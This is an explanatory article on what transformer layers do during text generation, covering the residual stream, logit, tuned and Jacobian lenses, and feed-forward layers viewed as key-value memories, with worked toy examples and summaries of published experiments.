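# What different transformer layers do when a language model generates text

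## How does a transformer produce the next token?

A large language model is a neural network that computes, for a given text, the probability of every token that could come next. A token is a word or a fragment of a word, and a model's vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens it works with. Most of these models are transformers, a design that Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017. A transformer passes each token through a stack of layers, around a dozen in small models and more than sixty in some large ones. The layers have much the same structure and differ mainly in their parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Any differences in what the layers do emerge during training rather than from an engineer's design, so researchers have to find them by experiment.

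Since about 2019, researchers have studied what different layers do in two main ways. Some have analysed the feed-forward layers, which hold most of a transformer's parameters. Others have stopped the computation partway up the stack and checked whether the model still generates the same text, and related experiments skip or remove layers. The findings also help researchers choose which layers to train probes on. Probes are small classifiers trained on the vectors inside a model to detect some property of its internal processing. All of this work depends on the arithmetic of a single forward pass, which is one run of a text through the stack.

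### From a token to a probability

The correct continuation of the prompt "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", adapted from a factual-recall example in *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023), is "baseball". In a decoder-only transformer, the type behind GPT and its successors, each position can draw on itself and earlier positions but not later ones. Only the last position, here "of", therefore has access to the whole prompt. The model predicts the next token from that position alone (*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, 2026).

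The model starts by looking up "of" in its embedding matrix, a table with one row of $d$ numbers for each token in the vocabulary, where $d$ is the width of the model. This row, $h_0$, carries no information about Wagner or sport. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) explains that a transformer with no layers could learn only which tokens tend to follow "of" in general, as "Obama" tends to follow "Barack".

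Layer 1 then changes the hidden state in two steps. Its attention sublayer first normalises the hidden state. Most current models do this by dividing it by the root mean square of its entries and multiplying each entry by a learned factor. Several attention heads then work in parallel. Each head computes a query vector for the current position, and a key vector and a value vector for each position up to and including the current one. The dot product of the query with each key gives a score for that position. A softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives weights that sum to one. The head uses these weights to average the value vectors, then multiplies the average by an output matrix to get $d$ numbers again. The layer sums these outputs over all heads and adds the total, called the attention output, to the hidden state.

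The feed-forward layer then normalises the updated vector and multiplies it by a matrix that expands it, classically to $4d$ numbers. It applies a simple nonlinear function, such as setting every negative number to zero, and multiplies the result by a second matrix that brings it back to $d$ numbers. The layer adds this output to the hidden state too. It processes each position separately. Only attention moves information between positions, so any information about Honus Wagner that the vector at "of" gains must come through an attention head, in this layer or a later one.

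In symbols, with $h_\ell$ for the hidden state at one position after layer $\ell$, $a_\ell$ for the attention output and $f_\ell$ for the feed-forward output:

$$a_\ell = \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(\mathrm{Norm}(h_{\ell-1}),\ \text{and the same for earlier positions})$$

$$f_\ell = \mathrm{FFN}_\ell(\mathrm{Norm}(h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell))$$

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + f_\ell$$

After the last layer, $L$, the model normalises once more and multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called a logit, and a final softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The program that runs the model then either takes the most probable token or draws one at random according to the probabilities.

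Suppose the model picks "baseball". It adds the new token to the text and runs it through every layer. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so the hidden states at the earlier positions cannot depend on the new token, and the model doesn't need to compute them again. It needs only their keys and values, which it has stored from earlier steps in the key-value cache. The cache has entries for every layer and takes up a lot of memory when the text is long. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) reports that its larger model needs only 10% of its predecessor's cache at a length of one million tokens, and presents this as one of the main gains of the new design.

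The cache also lets a hidden state serve two purposes. A middle layer's vector at "Wagner" helps predict the next word and supplies keys and values to every later position. A layer can matter a great deal for one of these purposes and hardly at all for the other.

### What the additions make possible

Because each layer only adds to the vector it receives, the final hidden state is a plain sum:

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} (a_\ell + f_\ell)$$

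Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel. Each sublayer reads from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix and writes to it by adding a vector. What one layer writes stays in the stream unless a later layer writes something that cancels it, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this.

Each layer adds to the vector, so layer 12's contribution is the difference $h_{12} - h_{11}$, which equals $a_{12} + f_{12}$. If each layer replaced the vector with a new one, no such quantity would exist. The unembedding is a linear map, so the logit for "baseball" also splits into one term for the embedding, one for each attention head and one for each feed-forward layer, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) shows. The final normalisation complicates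 this slightly because it divides by a number that depends on the whole sum. McGrath and colleagues hold that number at its value from the actual run, which makes the terms add up exactly.

However, the split counts only what a layer adds directly to the final sum. If layer 12 writes something that layer 20 reads and uses to make "baseball" more likely, the split credits only layer 20.

Addition also requires vectors of the same length, so every hidden state from the embedding to the top has the same $d$ entries. The unembedding is built for the last hidden state, but it can therefore be applied to any of them. The shared size lets researchers read a provisional prediction from a middle layer (the logit lens), have the model produce a token there (early exit), and train probes of the same shape on every layer. It does not guarantee that applying the unembedding to a middle layer's vector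 gives a meaningful result, so that has to be tested.

Some recent models no longer build the residual stream as a plain sum. *mHC* (Xie, Wei et al., 2025) widens the stream to several parallel vectors, and DeepSeek-V4 uses four. Each sublayer takes a weighted mix of the four as its input and adds its output to each of them with a different weight. A small matrix also mixes the four vectors with each other as they pass through the layers. Because the matrix's rows and columns each sum to one, the total of the four vectors still grows by simple addition, though the individual vectors do not. Anyone who wants to unembed an intermediate state must first decide how to combine the four vectors into one.

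Attention Residuals, a design described in *Depth Memory* (2026), goes further by making each sublayer's input a weighted average of the embedding and the earlier outputs. The model computes the weights with a softmax over depth. One layer's output can therefore count heavily in the next layer's input and barely at all ten layers up, and there is no single running sum to measure it against. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a working model built this way, which keeps ordinary addition only within groups of four layers. Nearly all the classic findings about layers come from models with the plain sum, so they may not hold for these designs.

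### Where the parameters are

In the classic design, attention uses four $d \times d$ matrices (for queries, keys, values and output), with $4d^2$ parameters in all. The feed-forward layer uses two matrices of size $d \times 4d$, with $8d^2$ parameters, or two-thirds of the combined total. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) used this count to argue that research had neglected the larger part of the network, since most earlier analysis had focused on attention. Their test model had 16 layers with $d = 1024$, so its feed-forward layers held about 134 million of 201 million parameters, leaving out the embeddings and some minor terms.

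The title of that work uses "key" and "value" in a different sense than attention does. In the title, a key is a column of the feed-forward layer's first matrix, which responds to a pattern in the input, and a value is the vector the layer writes in response.

Most current models have changed the feed-forward layer in one or both of two ways. The milder change is gating, in which the layer computes two expanded vectors instead of one and multiplies them entry by entry, so that one controls how much of the other gets through. Gating takes three matrices instead of two, so *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020) cut the expanded width by a third to keep the parameter count equal. It compared several gated versions on the same training task. One of them, SwiGLU, lowered the log-perplexity on unseen text from 1.677 to 1.636, which is a drop in perplexity from about 5.3 to 5.1 (taking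 natural logarithms). Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model gives to the correct token, so lower is better. A perplexity of 5 corresponds to the uncertainty of a fair choice among five tokens. Shazeer had no explanation for the gain.

SwiGLU is now standard in open models, including Llama 3 and Qwen 3, according to *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026). Not all open models with SwiGLU use the reduced width. *The Case for Co-Designing Model Architectures with Hardware* (2024) gives the expanded width of the largest Llama 2 model as $3.5d$, so the three matrices in each feed-forward layer have $10.5d^2$ parameters in total, compared with $8d^2$ in the classic design.

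Mixture-of-experts models replace the single feed-forward layer with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 384 experts in each of its 61 layers and uses six per token, plus one shared expert that every token passes through. Kimi K3 has 896 and uses 16, plus two shared ones, according to *GC-MoE K3* (2026). The rule that feed-forward layers hold about two-thirds of the parameters doesn't apply to these models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's published dimensions imply that its experts hold about 1.55 trillion of its 1.6 trillion parameters, and about 28 billion of the 49 billion that are active for any one token, or a little under 60%.

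This means that the feed-forward layer at layer 30, for example, no longer applies the same function to every token. The vector at "of" and the vector at "Wagner" may go through entirely different experts. In the first three layers of DeepSeek-V4, a fixed hash of the token's identity determines the experts, so "of" goes to the same ones whatever the context.

### Four things a layer's "role" can mean

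Researchers who write about the role of a layer may mean any of four things, which often lead to different conclusions about the same layer. The first is what someone can read from the hidden state after that layer, using the unembedding or a probe. The second is what the layer itself adds to the hidden state, $h_\ell - h_{\ell-1}$. The third is what breaks when an experimenter removes the layer or replaces its output, which is called ablation. The fourth is whether generation could stop at that layer and still produce the same text.

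The residual stream carries everything forward, so information that can be read at one layer may have been written by an earlier one. A probe that finds the topic of a sentence at layer 20, for example, may be picking up something that layer 3 wrote. The unembedding can also miss information in the stream. Elhage and colleagues found that embeddings and unembeddings mostly interact with a fairly small fraction of the stream's dimensions, which leaves the rest free for information that has no direct bearing on the next token.

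A layer's direct contribution to the output is also a poor guide to the effect of removing it. McGrath and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family on prompts like the one about Honus Wagner. For each layer, they computed its direct contribution to the logit of the top token, then measured how much that logit fell when they replaced the layer's output with its output on a different prompt. For most prompts and layers, the fall was smaller than the direct contribution, even though removing a layer can also disrupt the layers above it. The two measures correlated poorly except near the top of the stack. The mismatch arose because later layers compensated for the missing output. In one example, when the researchers ablated the attention sublayer of layer 18, the attention sublayer of layer 20 increased its own contribution and made up part of the loss, so the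 fall in the logit understated layer 18's contribution.

A layer can also write little and still matter for the next token. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) found that layers in the upper half of Llama 3.1 70B mostly write little compared with the size of the stream they add to. Skipping one of them barely affected the predictions for later tokens, but these layers mattered about as much as the lower ones for the token the model was about to produce. Most of these measurements used only ten grade-school math problems, so the broad pattern is more reliable than the exact curves.

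Removing a layer is very different from stopping at it. *Transformer Stages* (Kowshik and Loftus, 2024) summarises experiments by Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark in which models of 6.5 to 8 billion parameters tolerated the deletion of single middle layers well, but not of the first or last ones. Deleting layer 15 of 32 still leaves 17 layers above it to process the token. Stopping at layer 15 skips all 17, so the cache also lacks that token's keys and values for those layers, which the model would have used to process later tokens.

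Researchers usually measure how much a stopped or altered model's predictions differ from the original's with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_t P(t)\log\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$, where $P(t)$ and $Q(t)$ are the probabilities that the two versions assign to token $t$. This compares the whole distribution, not only the top token. It is zero when the two versions agree exactly and grows as $Q$ gives less probability to tokens that $P$ favours.

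Comparing models of different sizes also requires a common scale of depth. One option is relative depth, which is a layer's index divided by the number of layers. Layer 43 is the top layer of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so its relative depth is 1.0, while layer 43 of the 61-layer Pro version has a relative depth of 0.70. There is some evidence for using this scale. Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps to predict the hidden states of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model from those of a 1.5-billion-parameter one, and the best matches were between layers at about the same relative depth. This result covers only one pair of models from one family, so relative depth is still a convention that has to be checked case by case.

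## How can a prediction be read before the last layer?

In *interpreting GPT* (2020), the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist applied GPT-2's final normalisation and unembedding to the hidden states of its earlier layers, and called the method the logit lens:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}(\mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell)\,W_U)$$

A prediction can be read at an earlier layer by calculating the output the model would produce if all later layers added nothing. At the last layer, this calculation gives the model's actual output. Repeating it at every layer gives a series of provisional predictions.

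nostalgebraist ran the largest version of GPT-2, which has 48 layers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, on part of the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. In the lowest layers, the top token was sometimes nonsense and sometimes a word of roughly the right kind. Higher up it was usually sensible, even when it was wrong. After "model with 175", for example, the lens gave "million" at some layers before the model settled on a comma (the correct token was "billion"). In most cases the model's eventual choice already ranked fairly high by the middle layers, and the upper layers refined the order and the probabilities.

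GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so at $h_0$, before the first layer, the logit lens gives back roughly the input token. nostalgebraist expected that token to fade gradually, but after a single layer the lens's distribution already looked more like the final output than like the input. A second measurement showed a less abrupt change, since the input token often still ranked in the hundreds or thousands, which is high for a vocabulary as large as GPT-2's.

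The lens also missed information that the model had. In a text that repeated the words "when people say plasma", GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the lens ranked the word low until the last few layers. The model must have carried the word through the layers in a form the lens didn't pick up.

### Why the logit lens can mislead

The logit lens assumes that the middle layers represent each token by the same direction as the last layer does. nostalgebraist gave two reasons to expect this. Each layer adds to its input, so a layer can easily learn to leave most of the vector unchanged. Training also usually includes weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, which favours many small changes over a few big ones. But a model could rotate its hidden states at every layer and still carry out the same computation, and the lens would then fail.

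For example, a toy model might have three layers, hidden states of two numbers, no normalisation, and a vocabulary of "the", "football" and "baseball". Its unembedding has the columns (1, 0) for "the", (0, 1) for "football" and (−1, 0) for "baseball". If the hidden state after layer 1 is (2, 1), its dot products with the three columns give logits of 2, 1 and −2. The softmax turns these into probabilities of 72%, 27% and 1%, so the top token is "the". Layer 2 adds (−1, 1), which changes the state to (1, 2) and makes "football" the top token with a probability of 71%. Layer 3 adds (−4, −1), which changes the state to (−3, 1), so the model's final output is "baseball" with a probability of 88%.

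A second model does the same computation but stores its first two hidden states a quarter-turn anticlockwise, so that $(x, y)$ becomes $(-y, x)$. Its third layer undoes the turn. The logit lens now gives different answers at layers 1 and 2:

| After layer | First model's state | Logit lens | Second model's state | Logit lens | Logit lens after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | the | (−1, 2) | football | the |
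| 2 | (1, 2) | football | (−2, 1) | baseball | football |
| 3 | (−3, 1) | baseball | (−3, 1) | baseball | baseball |

The wrong readings are plausible words, and they suggest that the second model reached "baseball" a layer earlier than the first. The correction in the final column multiplies the first two states by a matrix that turns them back:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad (-1, 2)\,A = (2, 1), \qquad (-2, 1)\,A = (1, 2)$$

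The logit lens has similar problems with real models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) found that the lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of 32 in one example from GPT-Neo-2.7B. In BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, its top token was often just the input token in more than half of the layers.

They also found that the lens favoured certain tokens regardless of the text. To measure this, they averaged each token's probability over many texts, once for the lens and once for the model's final output, and compared the two averages. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the KL divergence between them was 4 to 5 bits for most layers. The same measure between the outputs of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, was only 0.0068 bits.

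Belrose and colleagues suggested two causes. The logit lens leaves out what the upper layers add, which may be far from zero on average. The hidden states also drift with depth. The farther apart two layers are, the more their hidden states differ in how their entries vary together.

### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues addressed both problems with a translator for each layer, which is a matrix $A_\ell$ and a fixed vector $b_\ell$:

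$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell A_\ell + b_\ell)$$

The matrix $A_\ell$ corrects for a change of basis, as in the toy example, and the vector $b_\ell$ represents what the upper layers add on average. Each translator initially leaves its input unchanged, so the tuned lens starts out identical to the logit lens. Training adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to reduce the average KL divergence between the model's final distribution and the lens's, while the model's weights stay fixed. Training took 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, and a full set of translators took less than an hour on one machine with eight graphics processors.

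A translator is trained to match the model's own output rather than the correct next token, so predicting the correct token where the model is wrong does not lower its training loss.

In tests on GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT, BLOOM, Pythia and GPT-NeoX-20B, the tuned lens had much lower perplexity than the logit lens and was far less biased towards particular tokens. A translator trained for one layer usually worked almost as well on nearby layers. Translators trained on LLaMA 13B also worked on Vicuna 13B, a chat model made from it, with no significant loss on conversations and a loss of at most 0.3 bits per byte on general text.

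A trained lens could still use patterns that don't affect the model's own output. To check, Belrose and colleagues searched for the directions in the hidden state whose removal changed the lens's output most. They then removed the same directions from the model's hidden states and ran the remaining layers. At layer 18 of 24 in Pythia 410M, the directions with larger effects on the lens's output also tended to have larger effects on the model's output, with a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction had a large effect on the lens's output but little effect on the model's.

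A second check tested whether changing the hidden state affected the lens's output and the model's output in the same way. The researchers took the ten most influential directions and replaced the hidden state's values along them with values from another text. In Pythia 160M, the effects matched somewhat better for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer. They also matched better in the upper layers than in the lower ones.

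### Linear shortcuts between layers

At about the same time, Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023), in *Jump to Conclusions*, developed a simpler correction. They ran 9,000 Wikipedia sentences through a model and recorded the hidden states at one random position in each. For any two layers $\ell < \ell'$, they then used linear regression to find the matrix that best predicts the later vector from the earlier one:

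$$\min_A \sum \lVert h_\ell A - h_{\ell'} \rVert^2$$

The tuned lens is trained to match the final probabilities, while a shortcut is fitted to match the vector itself. A shortcut also has no added constant, takes much less computation to fit, and can connect any two layers, whereas a tuned lens translator always maps to the last layer.

In the 48-layer GPT-2, shortcuts from early layers to the last one predicted the model's top token 28% to 45% of the time. Up to layer 44, they beat the logit lens by more than 20 percentage points. The gap was even wider in BERT, a model that fills in missing words rather than continuing a text. In BERT's first ten layers, the logit lens almost never matched the model's output, even when any of the model's top ten tokens counted as a match.

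Yom Din and colleagues also judged by hand whether BERT's top five tokens at each layer fitted the sentence grammatically. With shortcuts, 85.4% did, compared with 52.8% for direct readings. The maps were not specific to Wikipedia, since swapping them with maps fitted on news text lowered GPT-2's precision by only 5.5% in one direction and 8% in the other.

### Letting the upper layers finish

The tuned lens and the shortcuts both replace the upper layers with a single linear step. *SimLens* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) keeps the upper layers. It runs the whole prompt up to some layer $\ell$, then passes only the hidden states at the first and last positions through the remaining layers. The first position holds a start marker, and the last is where the model predicts the answer. The method needs no training of its own, but it only suits tasks with a one-token answer, such as "yes" or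 the letter of a multiple-choice option.

SimLens was tested on LLaMA-7B and Vicuna-7B with three sets of questions: ARC (school science), BoolQ (yes or no) and HeadQA (healthcare exams). At the layer where SimLens did best, its accuracy averaged 68.4%, compared with 25.2% for decoding the same layer directly. The gap varied widely. For Vicuna on ARC, SimLens scored 75.4% and direct decoding 72.9%, while for LLaMA on BoolQ, SimLens scored 84.9% and direct decoding 0.0%. Guessing between "yes" and "no" would get about half the BoolQ questions right. Since the scoring took the top token from the whole vocabulary, the zero suggests that direct decoding rarely gave either word.

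On three newer models, Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen 2.5 models, the best layer for SimLens was at most 0.7 points more accurate than the best layer for the logit lens, and in one case 1.1 points less accurate. SimLens could still be used to read the answer at an earlier layer. On ARC, it was 39.6 points more accurate than the logit lens at layer 21 of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 14.8 points more accurate at layer 16 of Llama 3.1.

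A correct SimLens answer at layer 16 means that by then the last position held enough information from the rest of the prompt for the upper layers to produce the answer. The hidden state may not have contained the prediction yet, because the upper layers still processed it. The only other position SimLens keeps is the start marker. Without it, the method needed more than 20 layers to match the full model on ARC, instead of 18.

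### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something other than the next token. Their aim was to find concepts that a model could put into words at some point, whether or not it was about to. They measured how a small change in a hidden state affects the final hidden states at the same position and all later ones. A table of such effects is called a Jacobian. They averaged it over positions and over 1,000 text samples of 128 tokens each, which gives one matrix $J_\ell$ per layer. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the average change in entry $j$ of the final state for each unit of change in entry $i$ of $h_\ell$. The reading is then:

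$$\mathrm{JLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}(\mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell J_\ell)\,W_U)$$

If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, the Jacobian lens is the same as the logit lens. Like the tuned lens, the Jacobian lens corrects for changes between layers, but it is not trained to match the model's output.

The three lenses gave different readings on a prompt where Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to work out that the question was about Mars before it could answer "red". The Jacobian lens gave "color" in the lower middle layers, then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also gave "Mars" and "red", but before 58% of the model's depth it gave only fragments of words. The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the depth onwards.

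In Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens gave useful readings from about 38% to 92% of the model's depth. Below that range the readings were mostly noise, and above it they showed the next token instead. Gurnee and colleagues call this middle range the workspace, by analogy with a theory of human consciousness, but acknowledge that its lower edge could be an artefact of the lens. The average Jacobian may be a poor guide to layers so far from the output.

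One experiment supports the lower edge without using the lens. The researchers replaced the embedding of a country's name with a mixture of two countries' embeddings and varied the proportions. In the early layers, the hidden state moved smoothly between the two unmixed cases. From about 38% of the depth onward, it stayed close to one or the other and switched sharply between them as the proportions changed. This shows that something changes at that depth, but not whether the layers below hold anything that the model could put into words.

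Averaging loses information at every depth, because the true effect of a hidden state depends on the text around it. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) tries to reduce this loss by sorting each layer's hidden states into eight clusters and averaging the Jacobian separately for each. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes another limit, which clustering does not remove: all three lenses work mainly with single tokens. For example, "prompt injection" appears in the Jacobian lens as two separate words.

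### Does a trained lens supply the answer itself?

A lens trained on the model's output might predict that output from hints in the hidden state before the model has computed it. In the toy example, a translator that multiplies the hidden state by zero and adds (−3, 1) gives "baseball" at every layer. It matches the final output perfectly on that one prompt, so it scores better on the training objective than the correct translator, which gives "the" after layer 1. Training on millions of tokens rules out this solution, since no constant fits every text, but it still rewards using any clue that helps predict the final output.

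Gurnee and colleagues found signs of this in Sonnet 4.5. They built six sets of prompts that each required a known intermediate concept, such as Mars, and checked how highly each lens ranked it. The Jacobian lens did best on all six sets, and the tuned lens did worst overall. On two sets, the tuned lens recovered almost none of the concepts. The next token in those sets was a full stop or a line break, which a lens trained to predict the next token would be expected to give. In the first third of the model, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came entirely from the added vector $b_\ell$, which is the same for every text and so doesn't reflect what the model was processing.

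These comparisons come from the developers of a rival lens, who used prompts chosen to bring out intermediate steps that don't appear in the output. The tuned lens was trained to match the model's next-token distribution, and on that task it did best at every depth and the Jacobian lens did worst.

The strongest evidence for the tuned lens comes from prompts whose worked examples had wrong answers, which Belrose and colleagues gave to BLOOM and two GPT-Neo models. The lens's accuracy peaked at an early layer and fell to chance by the last. A lens that only predicted the model's final answer could not have been more accurate than the model. But it could still have been predicting the answer the model would normally give, since it was trained on ordinary writing rather than prompts of this kind.

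The removal tests described above also support the lens, because they suggest that it relies on directions the model uses, but they don't show when the model arrived at its prediction. For example, a direction could represent the topic of a sentence and matter to both the lens and the model long before any layer had turned that topic into a particular word. The newer Jacobian lens also did better in this kind of test, at least on multi-step questions. When Gurnee and colleagues removed its direction for an intermediate concept in Sonnet 4.5, the output changed about twice as much as when they removed the tuned or logit lens's direction.

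A trained lens may also favour common tokens. The low bias that Belrose and colleagues measured does not rule this out. If a hidden state held no usable information about the next token, the translator with the lowest KL divergence would give the model's average output after every text. This lens would have no bias by their measure, but its top prediction would always be a common word such as "the". Common words in the early layers may therefore reflect a lack of usable information in the hidden state rather than the model's prediction. Gupta and colleagues have tested this directly.

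The choice of lens matters more for some questions than for others. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which studies when an open model can be used to explain a closed one, replaced its logit lens with tuned lenses in an exploratory check on 100 prompts and found no sign of a significant effect on its results. But lenses can disagree widely about the depth at which a particular word appears, as they did over "red". *Silent Dissent* (2026) makes such disagreements visible by using the logit lens and the Jacobian lens side by side on open Qwen, Llama and Gemma models.

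## What do feed-forward layers detect and write at each depth?

The lenses in the previous section decode the whole hidden state. Geva and colleagues studied the feed-forward layers on their own and split each layer into thousands of parts small enough for a person to inspect.

### A feed-forward layer as a memory

Let $x$ be the normalised hidden state that enters a feed-forward layer at one position. Leaving out constant terms, the classic layer computes

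$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = f(xK^\top)\,V$$

Here $K$ and $V$ each have $d_m$ rows of $d$ numbers, where $d_m$ is the expanded width. The function $f$ is ReLU in the model that Geva and colleagues studied, which means that it sets negative numbers to zero. The product $xK^\top$ is a list of dot products, one for each row of $K$, so the output is a weighted sum of the rows of $V$:

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{d_m} m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = f(x \cdot k_i)$$

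Each row $k_i$ of $K$ is a key, the matching row $v_i$ of $V$ is its value, and $m_i$ is the memory coefficient. The layer adds more of a value to the hidden state when the input points more strongly in the direction of the matching key. Researchers often call a key-value pair a neuron. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, still describes feed-forward layers this way.

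The word "memory" comes from an older design, the neural memory, which Sukhbaatar and colleagues described in 2015. It also compares an input with a set of keys and returns a mixture of values, but it uses a softmax:

$$\mathrm{MN}(x) = \mathrm{softmax}(xK^\top)\,V$$

For example, suppose there are two keys, $k_1 = (1, -1)$ and $k_2 = (-1, 4)$, with the values $v_1 = (-1, 0)$ and $v_2 = (0, 1)$. Under the toy unembedding from the previous section, the top token is "baseball" for $v_1$ and "football" for $v_2$.

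| Input | $x \cdot k_1$ | $x \cdot k_2$ | Feed-forward output | Softmax memory output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 2 | 1 | (−2, 1) | (−0.73, 0.27) |
| (−2, −1) | −1 | −2 | (0, 0) | (−0.73, 0.27) |

The first input matches both keys. The feed-forward layer adds twice the first value and once the second, which favours "baseball" over "football". The second input matches neither key, so the feed-forward layer adds nothing. The softmax memory gives the same output in both cases because a softmax depends only on the differences between the scores. Its weights always sum to one, so it returns a weighted average of the values even when no key matches. In a feed-forward layer, each coefficient depends only on its own key, so the layer can add any number of values at any strength.

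This follows from the algebra alone, so it holds for any ReLU feed-forward layer, even an untrained one. Experiments are needed to find out whether a trained model's keys respond to patterns that people can recognise, and whether its values favour particular next words.

### What the keys respond to

Geva and colleagues used a 16-layer model trained on WikiText-103, a collection of over 100 million tokens from Wikipedia. They randomly picked ten of the 4,096 keys in each layer. For each of these 160 keys, they computed the memory coefficient on every prefix of every sentence in the training data. The sentence "I love dogs", for example, has the prefixes "I", "I love" and "I love dogs". They then kept the 25 prefixes with the highest coefficients for each key.

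Graduate students in natural language processing looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of a key's 25 prefixes. They described each pattern and labelled it shallow (such as a repeated word or phrase) or semantic (such as a shared topic). They found at least one pattern for every key, and an average of 3.6 per key. Between 65% and 80% of the prefixes fitted at least one pattern.

For example, 21 of the 25 prefixes for one key in layer 5 ended with the word "press". Some were about pressing a button in a video game, others about journalists, and one about a wrestling move. Four prefixes related to news or the media, including three that also ended in "press", and three fitted neither pattern. The key seems to respond mainly to the word itself, regardless of its meaning.

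Shallow patterns dominated layers 1 to 9, where prefixes that activated the same key often shared their last word. Semantic patterns were more common in layers 10 to 16. One key in layer 1 responded to prefixes ending in "substitutes". A key in layer 6 combined a word with a topic, responding to military texts ending in "base" or "bases". In layer 16, the prefixes for one key were all about television shows but had no obvious wording in common.

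The labels depend on the annotators' judgement, so Geva and colleagues also ran a test without annotators. For each of 100 keys per layer, they took the 50 prefixes that activated it most strongly, removed the first token, the last token or a random one, and measured how much the key's coefficient changed. Removing the last token generally had a larger effect than removing the first. Removing the last token had less effect in the upper layers than in the lower ones, which supports the idea that upper keys depend less on the exact word at the current position. It doesn't show that upper keys respond to meaning, since a key that responded to a phrase a few words earlier would give the same result.

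*Looking into Black Box Code Language Models* (2024) found a similar progression in two models trained on program code. Keys in the lower layers mostly responded to keywords and short sequences, such as "func" in the Go language. Keys in the higher layers responded to broader subjects, such as calculating loss in deep learning.

### What the values write

To find out what a value contributes, Geva and colleagues multiplied it by the unembedding matrix and ranked the tokens by score. The memory coefficient multiplies every score by the same positive number, so it can make the distribution sharper or flatter but can't change the ranking. They then checked whether the value's top token was the one that came next after the prefix that most strongly activated the key.

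The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. From layer 11 the match rate rose quickly, up to 3.5%, or about 143 of the 4,096 values in a layer. A token picked at random from the vocabulary of about 270,000 would match only 0.0004% of the time.

Random picking is a weak baseline, though, because some words are far more common than others. "The" makes up around one word in twenty of ordinary English, so a value whose top token was "the" could match quite often whatever its key responded to. Shuffling the values among the keys would show how much of the 3.5% comes from common words, but Geva and colleagues didn't report this test. Some of their examples are clearly more specific. One layer 15 value had "part" as its top token, and "part" came next in 92% of its key's 50 strongest prefixes, as in "owing in large part". The figure was 84% for a layer 16 value whose top token was "line", as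 in "ship of the line".

Even in the best layer, at least 96% of values failed the test, partly because the test is strict. A value that favours many words about television fails unless its top token is the one that came next in a single sentence. Two looser measures gave more encouraging results. In deeper layers, the correct next token tended to rank higher in the value's list, even when it wasn't at the top. Geva and colleagues also took the 100 values that gave their top token the highest probability, 97 of which were in layers 11 to 16. For 46 of them, the top token matched the next token after at least one of the key's 50 strongest prefixes.

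The near-zero agreement in layers 1 to 10 is harder to interpret. The values there may not favour particular next words, and may instead add information that later layers use. Or they may favour next words in directions that the unembedding can't decode, like the rotated states in the toy model of the previous section. Geva and colleagues acknowledged this second possibility. They suggested that any change in the representation with depth might come from how feed-forward layers interact with attention, because looking up values and adding them gives no reason for such a change.

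Later work showed that the unembedding can give meaningful readings of some low-layer values. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) studied OPT models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. In the lower half of these models, they found neurons that each detect one to five particular tokens. One responds to "school" and its variants, and its value raises the scores of "girl", "boy" and "district" and lowers those of "school" and "School". More than 80% of these token detectors lower the scores of the tokens that trigger them, which removes information about the current word while adding information about the next. If the unembedding were unsuitable for reading these layers, the tokens with lowered scores should be arbitrary rather than match the neuron's triggers.

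### Are the strongest examples typical?

Geva and colleagues studied one model with 247 million parameters, which is very small by current standards. Only one annotator examined each key, so we don't know how often two annotators would have agreed. The annotators also saw only 25 prefixes per key, a very small part of each key's activity. On a typical input, 10% to 50% of the keys in a layer are active, so the average key must be active on at least a tenth of all prefixes, which is about ten million in a training set of this size.

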